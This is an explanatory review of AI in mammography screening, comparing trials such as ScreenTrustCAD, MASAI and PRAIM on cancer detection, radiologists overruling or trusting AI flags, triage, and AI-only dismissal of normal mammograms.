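False marks may have distracted the arbitrators. The 93 dismissed cases averaged 1.27 false marks each, compared with 0.52 for all women with cancer. But some of that excess arises because the 93 include cases where the AI marked only the wrong place, which must each have at least one false mark. Distraction could explain some of the 20 cases where the AI marked the cancer along with other regions, but not the 24 where it marked only the cancer.

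Earlier mammograms seem to have mattered more. They were available for 75% of the dismissed cancers, compared with 51% of all arbitrations in the AI arm. Arbitrators reported that the earlier images had changed their decision in 66% of the dismissed cancers that had them, or about 46 women. An area that has looked the same for three years is usually harmless, and the readers knew that the AI had not compared the new images with the earlier ones.

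This habit serves readers well most of the time. In *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)*, Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues (2026) reviewed 120 Norwegian mammograms that two AI programs had both scored in their top 5%, although the women remained free of cancer for up to six years. Two radiologists had earlier images for half of the women and rated 93% of those mammograms as negative. They had no earlier images for the other half and rated 58% as negative. Both radiologists knew that none of the women had cancer, which must have made them more willing to dismiss the marks, but they knew this about both halves. The habit fails for slow-growing cancers, and many of the 52 cancers that surfaced only three years later were probably slow-growing.

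The arbitrators rejected the AI's flags for 2,400 women, and they were right for 2,307 of them (96%). The other 93 had cancer. In total, the AI wrongly flagged 3,124 women without cancer, and the arbitrators overruled it for 74% of them. Had they accepted all 2,400 rejected flags, the recall rate would have risen from 3.9% to about 9%, and one in 26 of the extra women recalled would have had cancer. That falls to one in 50 if we count only the 48 women for whom the AI had marked at least one cancer correctly. Among the women who were recalled in the same arm, one in five had cancer.

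Even those 48 women might not have benefited, because a recall only leads to further tests, which can miss the cancer. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025) examined 119 interval cancers from a Swiss programme. Sixteen of these women had further tests after their screening mammogram, some including a biopsy, but the doctors did not find the cancer.

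### Live disagreements in Stockholm

The ScreenTrustCAD trial used an AI reader in a working screening service, where its readings affected which women were recalled. *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) reports on 55,581 women screened at one Stockholm hospital between April 2021 and June 2022. Two radiologists and Lunit's software read each mammogram separately. If any of the three flagged a mammogram, two radiologists arbitrated the case and could see the AI's score and the areas it had outlined.

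Because the researchers had recorded every opinion, they could work out what each pair of readers would have found. The first radiologist and the AI found 261 cancers, 4% more than the two radiologists, who found 250. The pair with the AI sent 21% more women to arbitration but led to 4% fewer recalls after it. AI-supported radiologists have read the hospital's screening mammograms since June 2023, according to Karolinska Institutet (2023).

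Of the 269 cancers found in the Stockholm trial, 19 had no flag from either radiologist, but the AI had marked the right place in all of them. Eleven of the 19 were invasive, and five of those were larger than two centimetres or had spread to the lymph nodes. The 19 include only cancers in women whom the arbitrators agreed to recall, and nobody yet knows how many cancers the arbitrators dismissed.

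In 2025 the same group published a closer look at the arbitrators' decisions. Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, in *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, sorted 5,489 arbitrations by who had flagged the woman. (This analysis covers 590 fewer women and 34 fewer cancers than the first paper. With so many cancers among them, the missing women had probably noticed a lump before screening.)

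| Flagged by | Arbitrations | Recalled | Cancers | PPV of recall | Cancers per 100 arbitrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 | 22% | 1.0 |
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 | 3.4% | 0.5 |
| Two radiologists, not the AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 | 2.5% | 1.4 |
| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 | 25.0% | 9.7 |
| All three | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 | 34.2% | 28.3 |

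The arbitrators recalled women three times as often when only a radiologist had flagged the mammogram as when only the AI had. However, a much smaller share of the women recalled after a radiologist's flag had cancer. Lunit (2025), which makes the software and helped fund the trial, called this a "trust gap" in a press release.

The two PPVs, 22% and 3.4%, exaggerate the difference between the flags, because arbitrators who recall only the most suspicious 5% of a group will nearly always have a higher PPV than arbitrators who recall 14% of it. The last column avoids this problem by counting cancers per 100 women discussed, whether or not they were recalled. The rate is about 1.0 for the AI's flags and 0.5 for the radiologists'. These rates are based on 19 and nine cancers, and if the two kinds of flag were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this wide about 9% of the time. The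 gap is smaller for invasive cancers alone. Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer* gives PPVs of 13% and 3.07% for those, which works out at 11 and eight cancers, or 0.6 and 0.4 per 100 arbitrations. A lone flag from the AI was therefore worth at least as much as a lone flag from a radiologist, but perhaps not much more.

The arbitrators had room to recall more of the women flagged only by the AI. If they had recalled these women at the 14.2% rate they applied to women flagged by only one radiologist, they would have recalled about 267 instead of 86. Even if none of the extra women had cancer, the PPV of these recalls would have been 7%, twice that for women flagged by only one radiologist. This doesn't show that the extra recalls would have found any cancers.

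Comparing rows that differ by a single flag gives better evidence that arbitrators undervalued the AI. The share of women recalled was 24 percentage points higher when the AI agreed with one radiologist (38.6% versus 14.2%) and 25 points higher when it agreed with two. When a second radiologist agreed with the first, the share was 43 points higher without the AI's flag and 44 points higher with it. The arbitrators thus gave a radiologist's flag nearly twice the weight of the AI's. But the number of cancers per 100 arbitrations was about 20 times as high when the AI agreed, compared with about three times as high when a second radiologist agreed.

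These counts exclude cancers among the women the arbitrators dismissed. Including those cancers would probably not justify the arbitrators' weighting, because the arbitrators dismissed more women flagged by the AI and one radiologist (388) than women flagged by two radiologists (269).

Arbitrators also gave little weight to the absence of an AI flag. They recalled 623 women whom only radiologists had flagged. Not recalling these women would have avoided almost half of the trial's recalls but missed 18 of its 235 cancers. An older retrospective study, *Using deep learning to assist readers during the arbitration process*, tested a veto of this kind on 2,257 recalls made after double reading with arbitration. The veto avoided 30% of the false-positive recalls but lowered sensitivity from 96.7% to 91.1%. The lack of an AI flag is a reason for arbitrators to hesitate, but it is too unreliable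 to justify overruling radiologists automatically.

### Distrust of the AI, or signs too faint to see

The London readers did not trust the AI much. Of the 21 who answered a survey afterwards, 15 "somewhat trusted" it, only five trusted it more than that, and one did not trust it at all. Twelve thought it unreliable because it flagged too many calcifications, and twelve thought it unreliable when earlier images existed. Only one of the 22 readers had used AI before the study, though all of them had practised on 100 cases with the answers supplied.

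Readers were also dissatisfied with the AI's assessment in 87% of the dismissed cancers, compared with 48% of all arbitrations in the AI arm. This is weaker evidence of distrust than it looks, because readers who have just overruled the AI will naturally say they disagree with it.

Dembrower and colleagues suggest another social influence. In Stockholm, arbitrators who saw a lone AI flag knew that two colleagues had already passed the mammogram, which may have made them more likely to pass it too. They might have dismissed a lone flag from a third human reader just as often. In a programme where the AI replaces the second reader, only one colleague has passed the mammogram, so this influence should be weaker and arbitrators might accept more of the AI's finds.

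To test whether arbitrators dismiss correct AI marks because they distrust AI, researchers would have to show them the same marks and vary only what they say about the source. Sossavi and colleagues did this with second readers rather than arbitrators. The second readers dismissed correct AI marks about equally often whether or not they knew the source. This is evidence against distrust as the main cause, but there were only 13 dismissals.

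The other explanation is that arbitrators look at the flagged spot and see nothing wrong with it. Radiologists have similar training, so a finding that worries two of them will usually worry a third. This could make arbitrators uphold radiologists' flags more often than the AI's, even if they did not know the source of each flag.

The Swiss study tests how often the signs are too faint. Subelack and colleagues mixed the mammograms that had preceded 242 interval cancers with 90 normal ones and gave them to three radiologists, who did not know which were which. An AI from the company iCAD could process the images of 119 of the 242 women. The radiologists agreed on further tests for 37 of these 119 women and saw no need for them in the other 82 (69%). The AI gave a score of at least 50 out of 100 to 51% of the 37, but to only 13% of the 82.

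In the manufacturer's reference data, 13% of women without cancer also score at least 50, so the study provides no evidence that, at this threshold, the AI could detect cancers that the radiologists could not see on a second look. Its high scores were concentrated on the cancers they could see. This is moderately good news for arbitration, because many of the AI's true finds are visible to people who examine them afresh. The dividing line is not sharp, however, since the three radiologists had discussed 27 of the 82 women before deciding against further tests.

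Both explanations probably play a part. In London, the AI had not correctly marked more than a third of the dismissed cancers with a known location, so the arbitrators had little evidence to persuade them. In Stockholm, the arbitrators preferred a second radiologist's opinion to the AI's, and whatever the reason, the number of cancers found makes that preference hard to justify.

Fear of liability might also influence arbitrators. Overruling the AI leaves a record of an ignored warning, which could encourage recalls, but an arbitrator who recalls a woman based only on the AI's flag may have to justify tests for a finding that no radiologist could see. The London study cannot show either effect, because its decisions had no consequences for patients. In Stockholm the decisions were real, and arbitrators still dismissed 95% of the flags raised by the AI alone, so any fear of being blamed for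 overruling it rarely changed the outcome. Dembrower and colleagues raise the question of medical responsibility mainly for a more radical arrangement, in which the AI reads alone and no doctor sees most of the mammograms.

### What interval cancers would show

The ScreenTrustCAD team planned to follow the women for 23 months and look for interval cancers that a reader had flagged and arbitrators had dismissed. As of early December 2026, the team does not appear to have published that follow-up.

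The most informative group would be the 1,800 women in Stockholm whom only the AI flagged and arbitrators then cleared. Norway's programme, which screens every two years, has 1.8 interval cancers per 1,000 examinations. At that rate, the Stockholm group would have about three. The London data suggest that it will have more. Arbitrators there rejected the AI's flags for 2,400 women, and 28 of these women (12 per 1,000) had an interval cancer within 39 months, about four times the rate among all the women in the study. Four times the Norwegian rate would mean about 13 interval cancers in the Stockholm group.

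A high number would show that the dismissed flags carried information, but it would not explain why the arbitrators dismissed them. To find out, researchers would need to check whether each cancer grew where the AI had placed its mark, and then have other radiologists reread the mammograms mixed in with normal ones, as in the Swiss study. If those radiologists could see a cancer at the marked spot, that would suggest the arbitrators had made an error. If they could see nothing there, the signs were too faint. If the cancer grew somewhere else, that would suggest the AI had identified a high-risk breast without finding the tumour.

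The trial cannot compare interval cancer rates for two radiologists with those for one radiologist plus AI, because both radiologists and the AI read every woman's mammograms and any of the three could send her to arbitration.

A newer trial from Stockholm, ScreenTrustMRI, shows that a normal mammogram can be much less reassuring for some women than for others. The trial used a different AI tool to estimate the risk that cancer had gone undetected. Gudmundsson (2026) reports in *AI pekar ut högriskgrupp för cancer efter normalt mammografisvar* that the tool rated 4,555 of 59,810 women with normal results as high risk. Of the high-risk women, 1,315 joined the randomised part of the trial, which offered some of them magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) and the others only their usual screening.

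The researchers then counted what they called early detection failures: interval cancers, invasive tumours larger than 15 millimetres, and cancers that had reached the lymph nodes. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports 26.1 failures per 1,000 women without MRI and 4.8 per 1,000 with it over 27 months. If the groups were equal in size, those rates correspond to about 17 women without MRI and three with it. Among women the tool rated as low risk, the rate was just under 3 per 1,000.

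This result fits the idea that many cancers are present but too faint on the mammogram for people to act on. It does not prove that idea, because a more attentive reader might have seen some of the tumours, and others may have started to grow after the mammogram.

### Ways to rescue the AI's correct flags

Warren and colleagues mention a proposal to recall women without arbitration when the AI is very confident. In *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations*, the 1% of examinations that the AI scored highest, about 10,200, included 63.5% of the cancers that screening had found and 8.1% of the interval cancers. About 39% of the women in this group had cancer, compared with about 9% in the next 1% and 4% in the third. Direct recall would therefore have to be confined to the very highest scores.

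Even in the top 1%, most of the benefit of direct recall would be protection against mistaken dismissals. Screening had already found 3,795 of the 3,942 cancers in that group. The other 147 were interval cancers, out of 1,812 interval cancers in the whole dataset. Direct recall would also move the disagreement to the clinic, where a doctor might look at the marked spot, see nothing and send the woman home.

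If arbitrators see nothing at the place the AI has marked, they could offer an MRI scan instead of arguing over the same image. The scan might show whether anything is there, but ScreenTrustMRI did not test this use. Its tool selected women by their estimated risk after a normal result. It is still a research tool and is not approved for clinical use. The researchers have not yet studied whether the extra scans save lives or are worth their cost. In London, scanning every woman whose AI flag the arbitrators had rejected would have meant MRI for about 5% of those screened.

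Warren and colleagues also suggest giving arbitrators more information, including the type of lesion and the AI's confidence in each mark. Confidence scores may not be enough, since the Stockholm arbitrators could see them and still dismissed nearly all the cases that only the AI had flagged. Lesion type looks more promising. In the Norwegian review, calcifications alone accounted for 72% of one program's false flags but only 25% of the cancers it scored highly. Masses with spiky edges made up 29% of those cancers and none of the false flags. These figures somewhat overstate the difference, because Martiniussen and colleagues included only false flags that both original radiologists had passed, and radiologists rarely pass a spiky mass.

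Feedback might help arbitrators judge when to give the AI more weight, which they currently have little chance to learn from experience. In London, only one in 26 of the AI flags they rejected was for a woman with cancer, and most of those cancers were found months or years later, when the arbitrators would no longer remember the case. A programme could collect these cases and show them to arbitrators with the AI's original marks. It could also tell them how often each combination of flags leads to a cancer diagnosis. In Stockholm, for example, about one arbitration in ten led to a cancer diagnosis when the AI and one radiologist had flagged the case, compared with about one in 70 when two radiologists had flagged it and the AI had not.

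## Using AI scores to choose between one reader and two

Arbitrators can dismiss an AI second reader's opinion, but in triage the AI's score matters earlier, because the programme uses it to decide how many people read the mammogram. Most women get low scores, and a second radiologist seldom finds anything in their images. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer imaging* describes a simulation in which one person read the mammograms that scored 1 to 7 out of 10 and two people read the rest. This cut readings by 32.6% without missing any cancer that screening had found. One of GEMINI's simulated workflows, which dropped the second reader when the AI and the first reader both cleared the mammogram, also did not change cancer detection.

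These simulations reuse the decisions of radiologists who had not seen the AI scores. The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested triage with radiologists who saw the score and knew when no colleague would check their reading.

### What the MASAI readers saw, and when

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports a study that enrolled women at four sites in south-west Sweden between April 2021 and December 2022. Once a woman's images were ready, a computer randomly assigned her to AI-supported reading or to ordinary double reading without AI. The analysis covers 105,915 women. Sixteen radiologists read the mammograms, and they rolled a die before each session to decide which group's to read. Differences in skill between the two groups' readers are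 therefore unlikely to explain the results.

In the AI-supported group, Transpara scored each mammogram from 1 to 10.

| AI score | Human readers | What they saw from the start | What they could switch on at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | One | The score | Nothing |
| 8 or 9 | One | The score | Marks on suspicious regions, each with its own score |
| 10 | Two | The score | The same marks and region scores |
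| 10, top 1% | Two | The score and an "extra-high risk" label | The same marks and region scores |

The score appeared in the worklist and on the image monitor, so the radiologists knew a mammogram's AI score before they looked at the image, but not which areas the AI had marked. They were instructed to read the case first and then turn on the marks. They did not have to record an opinion before turning them on, so MASAI has no unaided readings from this group.

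The researchers hoped the score would influence the radiologists, with a low score discouraging needless recalls and a high score making them search harder. They call this a "beneficial bias". They also told readers to recall every woman with the extra-high label unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. Readers used a good deal of discretion, and only 38.9% of these women were recalled. Any reader could refer a difficult case to a consensus meeting of two radiologists.

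### More cancers found with 44% fewer readings

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added two years of follow-up for interval cancers. The table combines its results with the earlier ones.

| | AI-supported reading | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
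| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms among them | 772 | 765 |
| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |

AI-supported reading found 29% more cancers per 1,000 women (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%). It needed 44% fewer readings, close to the maximum reduction of 50% possible when a person still reads every mammogram. Only 7.2% of the mammograms scored 10 and went to two readers.

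Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, and most of those were small and had not reached the lymph nodes. Screening found 16 triple-negative cancers in the AI-supported group and six in the other group, which eases the worry raised by the German screening unit. It found fewer lobular cancers in the AI-supported group, 31 against 40, although chance could explain that gap. The other 23 extra cancers were in situ, and none of the additional ductal ones was low-grade, the kind least likely ever to harm the woman.

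### Non-inferior does not mean better

The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers. In Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, the study's leader, Kristina Lång, says that these cancers are typically more aggressive and that their frequency is a central measure of how well screening works.

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is no more than slightly worse than the old one. Researchers must decide beforehand how much worse they would accept, and in MASAI this margin was 20% more interval cancers. The observed rate was 12% lower with AI (ratio 0.88, 95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The data are therefore compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. Because 18% is below the 20% margin, the AI-supported method met the criterion for non-inferiority.

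The result would show that AI support reduces interval cancers only if the whole confidence interval lay below 1, but it extends well above 1. If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a difference at least this large 41% of the time. In absolute terms, The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the difference as 0.21 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women, with a range from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more.

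Many reports dropped this distinction. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) states that AI support reduces cancer diagnoses in the following years by 12%. However, *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact in Reducing* (Hall, 2026) quotes the researchers as writing that the study "was not powered to show superiority". A European expert panel, in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, calls the reduction non-significant. If AI support does prevent 12% of interval cancers, a trial would need roughly 1.2 million women to have an 80% chance of showing it.

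The trial also passed its main test only narrowly. With 84 interval cancers in the AI-supported group instead of 82, the same calculation puts the upper limit at 21%, and the trial would have failed. The best estimate still favours the AI, but 175 interval cancers are too few to settle the question either way. There were also too few cancers of the aggressive subtypes. The AI-supported group had 43 invasive interval cancers of types other than the slow-growing luminal A, against 59 in the other group, and chance alone would produce a gap that wide about one time in nine.

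The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant (p = 0.031), but it is harder to interpret than it looks. Randomisation should have given the two groups about the same number of tumours, yet the AI-supported group had 420 known cancers and the other group 355. Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer were diagnosed in the next two years. Without AI, most of the other 65 would presumably have been diagnosed after those two years or never.

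Such cancers raise measured sensitivity even if finding them prevents no interval cancers. Adding 65 of them to the control group's results would raise its sensitivity from 262 of 355 (73.8%) to 327 of 420 (77.9%), which accounts for about four of the 6.7 percentage points between the groups. Finding these cancers early may still help the women, and the next screening round will give some idea of how many would have been found anyway. Allegretto reports in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* that Lång's team plans to study that round.

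### Which part of MASAI did the work

MASAI changed several things at once: the number of readers, the score in the worklist, the marks, and the instruction to recall women with extra-high scores. The trial compared this combination with double reading, so it cannot isolate the effect of any one change.

Triage removes a reader, so if the radiologists had read exactly as before, it could at best have kept detection the same, as it did in the simulations. The extra cancers must therefore come mostly from what the AI's output led radiologists to notice or recall. AI-STREAM, a Korean study described by Ciurescu and colleagues, supports this. One radiologist read each mammogram, and the software only gave support. Detection was 13.8% higher with the AI (5.70 against 5.01 per 1,000), without a significant change in recalls. AI-STREAM did not randomise women, and its readers started from a different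 baseline, so the gap between 13.8% and 29% does not measure what triage adds.

In ScreenTrustCAD, one radiologist plus an AI found only 4% more cancers than two radiologists. Hernström and colleagues suggest that MASAI did better because it used different software, or because its radiologists could see the AI's output while reading. The second explanation matters when deciding whether to hide that output. Hiding it keeps the two opinions separate, but arbitrators must then decide whether to act on cases that only the AI flagged, and in Stockholm they dismissed 95% of them. A radiologist who sees the AI's mark before reaching a decision may be easier to persuade than a panel that knows two colleagues saw nothing. Nobody has compared showing the output with hiding it in the same programme.

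MASAI also cannot measure automation bias among the single readers. Of the cancers that the software missed, the Nottingham readers found little more than half as many with AI as without it. A MASAI radiologist reading such a mammogram saw a low score and few or no marks, and had no second reader. Any cancers missed this way would be among the 82 interval cancers or would be found later. The total shows that these misses did not clearly outweigh the gains elsewhere, but it cannot be used to estimate how many there were.

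The radiologists' behaviour may have changed during the trial. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises results for the first 80,033 women, among whom the detection rate was 6.1 per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without, an increase of about 20%. For the increase across the whole trial to reach 29%, it must have been about 60% among the remaining 26,000 women. Chance could explain the difference. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists were learning to use the AI and perhaps trusting it more as recalled women turned out to have cancer. More trust would help radiologists detect the cancers the AI marks, but would make them more likely to overlook those it misses.

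Allegretto reports that Lång's team is now running the AI on the control group's mammograms to compare how radiologists did on low-scoring and high-scoring cases with and without AI. For low-scoring cases, this compares one reader who knew the score with two who did not. Comparing the single readers with only the control group's first readers would come closer to isolating the score's effect.

### PRAIM: a "normal" tag and a late alert

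A larger German study, PRAIM, used AI differently. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports its results for 461,818 women screened at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists still read every mammogram, and the software, from the Berlin company Vara, marked only those it could classify with high confidence. It tagged 56.7% as normal in the worklist before anyone had read them. For the most suspicious 1.5%, an alert appeared only if the radiologist had judged the mammogram normal, outlining the suspicious region and prompting the radiologist to reconsider. The software left the rest unmarked, an approach related to the deferral algorithms that researchers train for this purpose.

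The alert can only add recalls. It appears after the radiologist has formed a first opinion, so it can affect the initial search only if readers search less carefully because they know it exists. Eisemann and colleagues acknowledge that the tag, by contrast, may reduce recalls through automation bias.

Among the 260,739 women in the AI group, the alerts led to the following:

| Step | Women |
|---|---|
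| AI's score high enough for an alert | 3,959 |
| Alert shown, because a radiologist had passed the mammogram | 2,233 |
| Radiologist accepted the alert | 1,077 |
| Woman recalled | 541 |
| Cancer found | 204 |

Radiologists in PRAIM accepted 48% of the alerts they saw, and one alert in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis. In GEMINI, where the AI flagged ten times as large a share of women, finding one cancer took 122 extra reviews. The comparison is biased in PRAIM's favor because the women in GEMINI had already been through complete double reading. Eisemann and colleagues write that radiologists would have missed all 204 cancers without the alerts. Some would surely have been found anyway, since another radiologist also read each mammogram and a single suspicious opinion was enough for a consensus conference. Only follow-up will show what happened to the women in the 1,156 cases where radiologists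 rejected the alert.

### When radiologists choose which cases to read with AI

PRAIM was not randomised. Radiologists decided case by case whether to use Vara's viewer, and a woman counted in the AI group if at least one of her two readers had used it. Some radiologists read the mammograms tagged as normal in Vara's viewer, then switched to their usual software for the rest, because Vara's viewer at first couldn't enlarge all four images together and consensus conferences ran more smoothly when everyone had used the same program.

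This left the control group with more of the suspicious cases. The researchers had not foreseen it and had to change their analysis. They estimated, for each pair of radiologists and for tagged and untagged mammograms separately, how likely the AI viewer was to be used. They then gave most weight to the cases that could easily have ended up in either group. The correction changed the results a great deal:

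| | AI group, raw | Control, raw | AI group, corrected | Control, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 | 6.4 | 6.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls per 1,000 | 44.5 | 38.4 | 37.4 | 38.3 |
| PPV of recall | 14.5% | 15.6% | 17.9% | 14.9% |

After adjustment, detection was 17.6% higher with AI (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The raw difference is about 8%, and the raw recall rate is higher with AI, not lower. The adjustment was right because the raw figures compare different kinds of cases and different radiologists, but it makes the size of the benefit depend on a statistical model. The researchers tested the model with a pretend intervention that should have had no effect, and it estimated an effect of 0.8% (interval −9.9% to 11.6%). This is reassuring, but the interval still allows for a bias about two thirds as large as the reported gain.

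In PRAIM, carcinoma in situ accounted for 0.6 of the one extra cancer found per 1,000 women. The rise in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, was not statistically significant. The objection that AI finds cancers that would never have caused harm therefore applies more strongly to PRAIM than to MASAI. PRAIM's interval cancer results, which would help to answer that objection, were not yet available when the paper appeared.

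The published counts allow a rough check of whether the "normal" tag made radiologists miss cancers. In the AI group, radiologists found 20 cancers among 154,891 tagged mammograms, or 0.13 per 1,000. In the control group, they found 25 among 107,164, or 0.23 per 1,000. Chance would produce such a gap about 6% of the time. However, the AI group recalled a slightly higher share of tagged women (1.2% against 1.1%), whereas we would expect fewer recalls if the tag had made radiologists less careful. The comparison also doesn't account for differences between the radiologists, and some control readers had seen the tag in the worklist. Still, the gap is a reason to examine the question properly in the follow-up data.

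### Routine use in Denmark, and the wait for other trials

*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports results from Denmark's Capital Region, around Copenhagen, which has used AI in routine screening. After the region introduced AI, cancer detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 women, false alarms fell from 2.39% to 1.63% of women, and PPV rose from 22.6% to 33.6%. Reading work fell by 33.5%, which implies that about two thirds of the mammograms had a single human reader.

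False alarms fell much more than in MASAI, where they hardly changed. Low scores may have reassured radiologists about harmless findings, as the MASAI researchers had hoped. But because this was a before-and-after comparison, the fall could also reflect other differences between the two periods, such as changes in equipment, staff or the women who attended.

As of January 2026, MASAI was the only randomised trial of AI-supported mammography screening to have reported results, according to Allegretto. The review by Ciurescu and colleagues, which covers publications up to 2025, includes no other randomised trial comparing AI-supported with standard reading. Ciurescu and colleagues pooled MASAI with ScreenTrustCAD and AI-STREAM and got a detection ratio of 1.13 (interval 0.83 to 1.55), but they advise against using the pooled figure because the three studies addressed different questions. MASAI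 used one AI program and one make of mammography machine, in a country that recalls few women, and nearly all its radiologists had more than five years' experience. Trials with other designs, including Britain's EDITH, should show how far the Swedish result applies elsewhere. Many Swedish regions are already introducing AI-supported screening, Lund University reports.

### Searching for cancer where there is almost none

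Triage sorts cancers as well as mammograms. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* shows how strongly, in women without earlier breast surgery or biopsy markers:

| AI category | Share of mammograms | Cancers radiologists found |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 63.9% | 0.6 per 1,000 (about 1 in 1,700) |
| Intermediate | 33.0% | 10.4 per 1,000 (about 1 in 96) |
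| Elevated | 3.1% | 136.0 per 1,000 (about 1 in 7) |

A radiologist who read 5,000 mammograms a year from the low category would find three cancers. In PRAIM, the viewer offered a list of only the mammograms tagged as normal, so that radiologists could read them quickly one after another. Radiologists in the AI group found one cancer for about every 7,700 mammograms tagged as normal.

Cancers are easier to miss when they are rare. In an editorial quoted in Hall's *Mammography Study* (2025), the visual-search researcher Jeremy Wolfe calculates that if 0.4% of women have cancer and AI triage removes half of the mammograms, the share with cancer among the rest rises only to 0.8%. Cancer is still rare at that rate, so we should not expect this kind of triage to make readers much more alert. MASAI's score of 10 is different because radiologists who see it know that the mammogram belongs to a small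 group in which cancer is fairly common.

Readers' expectations of how common cancer is may matter as much as the true rate. Wolfe asks whether radiologists with AI behave as though cancer were far more common than it is. In the Dutch eye-tracking study, which used a similar display, radiologists reached the cancer about as quickly with AI as without (3.8 seconds with AI and 3.4 without). Its researchers think that readers began their usual search with the AI's overall category in mind, and concentrated on the marked regions only after switching the marks on. That fits the order MASAI prescribed. But half of the Dutch cases had cancer, so the study cannot show how people search a list with one cancer in thousands.

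If the AI sorts well, radiologists do limited harm by paying less attention to exams with low scores. At the rates in the table, the low category contains about 5% of the cancers that radiologists found. If they had missed half of those, total detection would have fallen by 2 or 3%, and a small improvement in detecting the other 95% would make up for it. This calculation leaves out the cancers that radiologists actually missed, an unknown number of which are also in the low category.

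### Mammograms that no one reads

If radiologists find so little in the lowest group, a programme could stop having them read those mammograms. In September 2026, Vara obtained European certification for software that makes this possible. The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* sets out the terms. If the AI classifies a screening mammogram as clearly normal, it may report that result without any radiologist reading the mammogram. At least one radiologist must read every other mammogram. The certificate covers only organised screening, not women referred because of symptoms. Programmes do not have to adopt the method, and Vara does not expect them to do so immediately. The company has added a monitoring system that returns a site to full human reading if its results drift outside set limits.

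The case for dismissal by AI starts with the shortage of radiologists. Vara points out that about 97% of screening mammograms are normal, yet programmes pay for two people to read each one. PRAIM gives the best estimate of the trade-off. For every 10,000 women screened, about 5,700 mammograms would go unread, about 65 fewer women would have false alarms, and one cancer that radiologists had found would be missed. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that detection would still be 16.7% higher than without AI.

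That last figure makes dismissal look better than it is. The gain comes from the alerts, which a programme can use while radiologists still read every mammogram. Compared with what PRAIM actually did, dismissal would save 57% of readings and 13% of recalls, but find between 1 and 2% fewer cancers. It would save only about 43% of reading time, because radiologists already read the tagged mammograms faster (an average of 39 seconds, against 67 for the others). MASAI's triage saved 44% of readings, and a person still looked at every woman's images.

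*Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a Norwegian simulation that went further, with radiologists reading only the examinations that the AI rated as high-risk. Across 30,724 examinations, this approach would reduce reading by about 70% and miss 2.7% of the cancers found at screening.

Supporters also make a weak argument from the negative predictive value, the share of women passed by the AI who do not have cancer. Diagnostic Imaging (2025) reports 99.8 to 99.9% for one AI program, about the same as for radiologists. But in a screening programme where 60 of 10,000 women have cancer, calling every mammogram normal without looking would give 99.4%.

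The Next Web points out that PRAIM did not test dismissal. Radiologists read all the tagged mammograms, and the results for leaving them unread come from a later calculation, which assumes that radiologists would read the remaining cases as they do now. MASAI's first author, Jessie Gommers, also told ecancer that her study "does not support replacing healthcare professionals with AI", because at least one radiologist read each mammogram.

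Nam, Fensore and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models*, argue that replacing both readers is a different task from replacing one. A second reader only has to add something to an existing reading, whereas a system that reads alone should give reasons that a clinician can check. It is not obvious what reasons a system could give for calling a mammogram normal. The risk of undetected errors is a stronger argument for their distinction. When an AI second reader fails on a new machine or after a software update, a radiologist may still see the cancer. When the AI reads alone, the mistake stays hidden until the woman develops symptoms or comes to her next screen. Monitoring detection rates would reveal a large failure, but a site that missed one more cancer per 10,000 women would see no change.

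Women are also recalled for symptoms they report at screening, such as a lump, which may not show on the mammogram. In MASAI, such symptoms accounted for 15% of recalls in the AI-supported group. A programme that lets the AI dismiss cases would have to send women who report symptoms to a person, whatever their score.

The main unknown is how many cancers are in the mammograms that the AI calls normal. PRAIM's count of 45 includes only those that radiologists found. Both the radiologists and the AI missed any others, so dismissing these mammograms would not add to them. Counting these missed cancers would show how many more a better reader could find. PRAIM's planned follow-up covers 262,055 women whose mammograms the AI tagged "normal", which is enough to make that count.

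## Training a model to defer and to complement radiologists

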